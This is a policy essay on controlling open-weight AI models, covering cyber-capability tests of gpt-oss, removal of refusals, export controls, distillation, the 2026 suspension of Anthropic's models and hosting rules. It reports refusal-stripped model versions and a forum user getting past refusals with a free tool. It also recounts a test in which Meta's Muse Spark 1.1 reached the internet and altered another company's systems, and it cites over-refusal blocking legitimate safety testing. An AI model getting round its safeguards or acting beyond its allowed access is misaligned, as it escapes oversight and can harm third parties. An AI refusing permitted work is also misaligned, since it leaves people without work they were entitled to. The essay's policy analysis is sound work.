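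The extra hacking practice made no clear difference. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. The model failed mostly because it mismanaged its time or gave up on promising ideas, not because of anything specific to security. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss stayed below the High capability level even after this training, and the company released it.

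OpenAI gave its rivals' open models no extra training, so gpt-oss probably looked more dangerous relative to them than it was. But a better attacker might have got further, because the training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and nobody tried training it on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can reveal a danger but cannot show that a system is safe.

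The verdict was about one model in 2025 and would not carry over to a stronger one. A year later, Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated network attack in one of its attempts. Wallace and colleagues had expected such progress, and warned that even small open models might eventually reach High. They also warned that if each release is judged only by what it adds to existing models, open models could reach a dangerous level through a series of small improvements.

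OpenAI's test assumed that people would strip out the refusals, and they did. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of stripped versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release. They also note that OpenAI had postponed the release for extra safety testing, and that within weeks of the release DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. As far as anyone can tell, the test informed only OpenAI's decision. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing is meant to close this gap.

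### Do removable safeguards deter casual users?

People who defend refusals on open models argue that most people use a model without modifying it, and that someone who asks for something harmful on impulse may drop the idea when the model refuses. The contributor to the deepfake project who thought a filter would stop a lot of people made the same argument. Defenders rarely claim that refusals stop experts.

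Safeguards plausibly restrain casual users, but nobody has measured this directly. Sokhansanj's figures suggest that a casual user of an unaltered model would meet a refusal about four times in five. No one sees whether a person with a downloaded model then gives up, rephrases the request or searches for an altered version. A provider of hosted models could study this in its own records, though its users might behave differently from people who went to the trouble of downloading a model.

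The indirect evidence is mixed. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many hosts. A casual user who wants one therefore usually has to download and run it, which probably discourages some people. But *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that criminals increasingly build malicious services on uncensored models. Customers of these services need no more skill than customers of a nudify site. The number of altered models has also grown about tenfold since 2024, which makes them easier to find.

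WYSU collected some cases of misuse. In a chat room for Islamic State supporters, someone claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a criminal forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls with AI asked how to get past a model's refusals, and another user recommended a free tool. These are anecdotes, but the deterrence argument needs to explain cases like the second, in which the refusal stopped the user only until someone replied.

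Refusals also obstruct people with good reasons to ask. SaferAI could not complete its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model consistently refused, and Hugging Face had the same problem during an emergency. Both were using or trying to use hosted models. Security researchers need models that will discuss attacks, and the police may use them to simulate a terrorist plot, according to people WYSU interviewed. The developer of one tool for removing refusals objects on principle to a handful of companies deciding what everyone may ask.

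Legitimate professionals can get round an open model's refusals as easily as criminals can. A security team or a ransomware gang can install an altered version in an afternoon, so the safeguards hinder neither much. They still affect people who use the model without altering it. They can protect a teenager in a crisis who asks how to hurt himself, but they can also obstruct a nurse who needs to know what dose of a drug is lethal.

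Refusals on open models take little effort to add, and they seem worth having for harms where the person asking would often give up if refused. They are a poor reason to publish a model that could help design a pathogen or break into a hospital's network, because the few people who would try this are motivated, and any one of them only has to find a copy from which someone else has already removed the refusals.

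## Where can the spread of open weights still be controlled?

Anyone can download a model that somebody else has altered to remove its refusals, so a government that wants to slow the spread of a dangerous ability has to act at some other point between the chip factory and the user. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The table lists the possible control points in that order, from chip factory to user.

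| Control point | Who can refuse | What they have tried | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chip makers and governments that license exports | Limits on selling chips and chipmaking machines to China | Smuggling, or needing fewer chips |
| Training | Owners of data centres | An American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres | Data centres that the rule does not reach |
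| Theft and distillation | The developer of the original model | Security rules, closing accounts, hiding the model's reasoning | Leaks and fraudulent accounts |
| Decision to publish | The developer and its government | Voluntary review in the United States, the EU's AI Act | Publishing from another country |
| Hosting sites | Companies such as Hugging Face and GitHub | Removing models or limiting access to them | Other hosts and file-sharing networks |
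| Cloud services | Companies that rent out chips or run models for customers | A proposed American reporting rule that never took effect | Private machines and foreign providers |
| Final use | Employers, public agencies and courts | Bans on government purchases | Private use that nobody sees |

### Chips and computing power

Few companies can make advanced chips, and a chip is a physical object that officials can trace. Since 2022 the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to keep chipmaking equipment out of China. The United States later extended its controls to computing that foreigners rent over the internet, according to American Action Forum, a Washington think tank.

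American policy on chip exports has also changed direction several times. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that the government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in December also allowed sales of the more powerful H200. A simple comparison of Chinese models before and after "the controls" would therefore mix periods with different rules.

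Export controls have not prevented strong open releases. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive models, because developers can also improve a model with more efficient algorithms. The shortage of chips may even encourage companies to publish their weights. Webster points out that a Chinese startup with few chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model for those users.

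In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule restricting Chinese developers' use of data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, which normally releases a major model every six months, expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This forecast comes from unnamed sources, but it gives a rough estimate of the rule's possible effect.

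Suppose each new open model matches what hosted models could do three months earlier. An ability that appears in a hosted model just in time for the next open release reaches open models after three months, while one that just misses it arrives with the following release. With a release every six months, the average wait is 3 + 6/2 = 6 months. With a release every 12 months, it is 3 + 12/2 = 9 months. Doubling the interval from six to 12 months therefore adds about three months.

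In Commey's formula, the three-month delay raises the chance that defenders finish first within a year from 0.55 to 0.64 at his baseline speed, if attackers wait for the open model. For defenders who need two years on average, the chance rises only from 0.18 to 0.23. Both estimates assume that Moonshot is the only developer publishing open models. If Z.ai or DeepSeek releases an equal model during the delay, the gain shrinks, unless the rule slows them too. The gain would be larger if a chip shortage also made each new model weaker.

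Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. A delay may satisfy people who want time to repair software, but it is a poor result for those who want the United States to stay permanently ahead.

### Distillation and theft

Distillation lets a developer make up for some of the computing power it cannot buy. In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei called it much more efficient than training a model from scratch and said it could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not make them equal. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in a joint report that November, finding that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this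 argument because it sells such models. Nobody has published an estimate of how far behind Chinese models would be without distillation.

Providers can refuse customers they suspect of copying their models, but the copying is hard to spot when a developer spreads its requests over thousands of accounts. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic tried in October 2026 to make its answers less useful for copying by restricting users from editing earlier parts of a conversation. Users could make such edits to draw out the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is valuable training material because it shows how the model reached an answer.

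The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that such measures and the data-centre rule are delaying Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The two restrictions arrived at nearly the same time, so it will be hard to tell which caused a delay. The House committee also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, so blocking accounts at Anthropic and OpenAI would not cut off every source of training data.

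The US government has mostly left this control point to the companies. It considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Zhou reports that by mid-October it had not listed any of them for distillation.

Theft is easier to guard against while only one company holds the weights, as the leak of LLaMA showed. The developer of a hosted model mainly has to protect its own computers and staff, though weights stolen in a single break-in would be as impossible to recall as weights it had released.

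### The American rule on weights

The Biden administration issued the first American export rule for model weights in January 2025, as part of the Framework for AI Diffusion. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), later training such as fine-tuning counted towards the total, but the rule did not necessarily cover the model's architecture or supporting code.

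The AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into tiers. A company could not export controlled weights to countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. Outside the top tier of close allies, only companies with headquarters in a top-tier country could store the weights, and their data centres had to meet strict standards for physical security, computer security and staff.

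Published weights were exempt from export controls. Export law treats information as published if anyone may have it and pass it on, so the exemption depended partly on a model's licence. Because of the exemption, a company that could not send its strongest weights to one customer in China could still post them online for everyone, including Chinese customers. In the encryption dispute of the 1990s, by contrast, posting source code online could count as an illegal export.

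A second exemption covered hosted models weaker than the best open ones, even if their training had passed the threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. There was little point in guarding a model when anyone could download a better one. But the exemption also meant that every strong open release, wherever it came from, would reduce the number of protected models.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, told officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement. The rule had lasted about four months and left no evidence of whether it could slow anything. That August the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that the United States should export open-weight models rather than ban them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

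Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* explains why extending export controls to open models would be difficult. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access. Thieves and intermediaries could still get copies, as they do with chips, and the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. The article recommends assessing the dangers of each model and restricting the most dangerous ones to vetted researchers. Those restrictions would apply before publication and would not depend on guessing a downloader's nationality.

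### Anthropic's models go offline

The strongest test of government control over a hosted model came on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

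The government feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method for bypassing them consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the method had uncovered a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because the government's letter gave no details and Anthropic was defending its own product.

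The directive also stretched the law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power it lacked to control such use. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to every foreigner in the world. One American customer with employees in Canada sued.

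A second letter, on 26 June, let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026), the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June in return for security commitments, and access began to return the next day. Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed.

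With one letter to one company, the directive cut off Fable 5, which by Anthropic's count had hundreds of millions of users, and left nobody with a working copy. No government could do that to Kimi K3. But the order also kept Fable 5 from American hospitals and software companies for 19 days, and it is hard to say whether it prevented any attacks.

Determined users also had alternatives. The day after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence, and a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, as Lawfare reports. Both developers must have prepared their models beforehand, so they were not responding to the directive. GLM-5.2 was also some months behind the best hosted models at hacking, so GPT-5.5 was the better substitute. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), from Foreign Policy In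 Focus, concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. That is plausible, but Anthropic's new commitments explain the reversal equally well.

According to Lawfare, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Restricting one of several equally capable models mostly moves its users to the others. But it can still influence the whole industry if other companies expect the same treatment. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, and the company received approval for a broad launch on 8 July.

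### Reviewing models before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June had ruled out a mandatory licence for publishing AI models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the directive made the government's "voluntary" review compulsory in practice, because companies had seen what could happen to them. It also warns that a president could use secret approvals to reward friends and punish opponents.

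The administration finished its review framework in early August but did not publish it. The framework covers only the most advanced hosted models and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials discussed separate measures against Chinese models, including one that would let American companies host the models only if the companies guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. They had not settled on any of these measures by August.

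The review therefore covers models that a provider can still correct or withdraw, but not those that nobody can recall. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) describes a security test in which Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that version should get less scrutiny.

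Supporters of the exclusion can reply that Chinese developers were never likely to join a voluntary scheme, so extending it to open models would have burdened only American ones. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap considerably. Excluding open models therefore also excludes most of the Chinese competition.

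A compulsory review would face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights as speech, but that requiring official permission to release an open model would still be a prior restraint. They argue that Congress must authorize the requirement and that the reviewing agency would have to decide quickly. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and would build the legal protections into any licensing scheme regardless. In the encryption case, Judge Patel objected to a scheme with no deadlines and no court review, so a law that provided both would stand a better chance.

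### Beijing and Brussels

An American rule binds only American developers, and most of the strongest open models currently come from China. If Washington forbade Meta to publish a model, users, including attackers, could download a comparable Chinese one instead, and Meta would lose customers. Webster writes that the Chinese government has the power to stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so it evidently did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

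Open models bring China influence and goodwill abroad, and they undercut expensive American services. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the approach to Huawei's in telecommunications, where a cheap product led customers to depend on the company's other products. According to Sharma, Chinese companies give away the weights and sell the services around them.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead China to end open releases, because the state already watches the internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks a serious cyberattack on Chinese systems, or proof that a model could help someone create a pathogen, is more likely to change officials' minds. Even then, they might require developers to filter the training data rather than forbid publication. They may also believe they have time, since American companies will probably encounter any new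 danger about six months earlier. The Chinese government's choice therefore depends partly on what happens with hosted models in the United States.

Companies may stop publishing weights for commercial reasons before any controls make them stop. In 2026 Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 on its own service, a decision Webster attributes to its large cloud business. It returned to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8, but asked other companies that host the model for a share of their revenue.

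The European Union's AI Act covers open models directly. It excuses developers of freely licensed models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American rule of 2025. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights.

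Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine these models, require a developer to restrict or withdraw one from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers could persuade a company with European customers to test a model before publishing it. They are much weaker after publication, since a recall order cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. They also matter less to a foreign developer that earns nothing in Europe, although the Commission could still put pressure on European companies that offer its model. Özcan and colleagues argued in 2025 that existing rules were not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can remove. It is too early to tell whether the Commission's new powers answer that criticism.

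### Hosting sites

Hugging Face had no content policy to apply when it faced its first well-known dispute over a dangerous model. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board known for racism. He let it post there over 30,000 times and then put the model, GPT-4chan, on Hugging Face. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) recounts that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, stepped in after three days. He was at first willing to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let people try it in a browser or launch it with one click. Staff later blocked access completely.

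Delangue's first proposal would have kept out casual visitors while letting researchers download the file. Hosts have since developed similar partial controls. They ask users to log in, accept a licence or request permission before a download, and they scan some uploads automatically. Gorwa and Veale found that hosts were setting these rules themselves, without clear legal guidance. They also note that a model is harder to judge than a post or picture, because it is a tool whose uses the host cannot foresee.

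Hugging Face's rules seem to have kept out many image models of real people, but the site still carries thousands of language models that do not refuse requests. Moderators could not inspect every upload. The site has more than two million models, and one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 167 years to inspect two million at ten minutes each.

A rule aimed at a few named frontier models would be much easier to apply. MacCarthy would forbid American hosts and cloud companies to offer any open model that failed a safety assessment. He argues that malicious people could not easily get the weights without these services, and that a ban would push dangerous models into the same hidden parts of the internet as stolen credit cards. He adds that governments outlaw copyright infringement and child abuse images even though some people still break those laws.

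Most people would probably stop using a banned model, but others could still get it, since Mistral has already distributed a model through BitTorrent and a Chinese host would be outside American law. The history of face-swap software suggests that blocked files remain available to people who know where to look. Removal would therefore delay casual users most. It would also have to happen very soon after publication, because one early download is enough to supply everyone else.

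### Clouds and final users

Cloud companies can refuse to serve people who have the weights but lack the chips to run them, which is most people for the largest models. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, but the proposal never took effect. It covered training, but most misuse would involve running a finished model, which takes far less computing. Stout, who wants the United States to abandon export controls, thinks firms providing access to models are often better placed to deal with misuse and security threats.

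Customers who rent chips and run a model themselves are harder to supervise than those who pay a company to run it for them, because the cloud company may not know which model is running. To detect misuse, it would have to inspect private work, which would drive away the hospitals and banks that chose open weights for confidentiality. An attacker can also rent from a less careful company abroad. As running costs fall, more people will be able to use their own machines.

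Rules on end use can control organisations that obey the law. Some American rules already stop government bodies from buying Chinese models, and a bill introduced by Senator Josh Hawley in 2025 would have banned imports and exports of all models between the United States and China. The House committee compares Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American telephone companies kept buying that equipment after an official warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

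The committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. It recommends finding out which models are in use. That would help an organisation worried about hidden flaws that ordinary tests may miss, but it would not stop a criminal. Amodei makes the same objection to banning these models in American businesses.

### The case for acting early, and its costs

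The argument for concentrating on chips, distillation and testing before release is mainly practical. At those points officials deal with a few large companies, and a refusal can still prevent a model from being built or released. Later controls have to reach thousands of hosts or millions of users, and one failure can undo them. Amodei adds that restricting chips slows developers that American law cannot otherwise reach.

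Acting early also means deciding before anyone knows exactly what a model can do. A chip restriction slows a company training a medical model as much as one training a hacking tool. Testing before release is more precise, but its fixed cost is a bigger burden for a small developer than for Google, and Amodei himself would exempt less capable models built by startups and universities. If only the richest companies can afford to pass the tests, the public will have fewer models to choose from, and fewer people will influence how the strongest ones behave.

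Researchers would lose the most from restrictions on publication, because many experiments need the weights. Just Security's proposal to give vetted researchers full access would preserve part of that work. But someone would have to vet them, and an unknown student in a poor country would find it harder to qualify than a professor at Stanford. The two students who replicated GPT-2 had never worked on language models before.

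The June directive exposed a further problem for smaller countries. A foreign government that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a dispute between an American company and an American department. A country with its own copy of an open model cannot lose it that way, and Rio de Janeiro could build on Qwen without asking anyone's permission. Those countries may still depend on China for the next version and for the services around it, as Sharma warns. But if Washington controls hosted models this abruptly, other governments have good reason to want weights that nobody can switch off, and a reason to refuse the international cooperation that any rule on publishing them would need.
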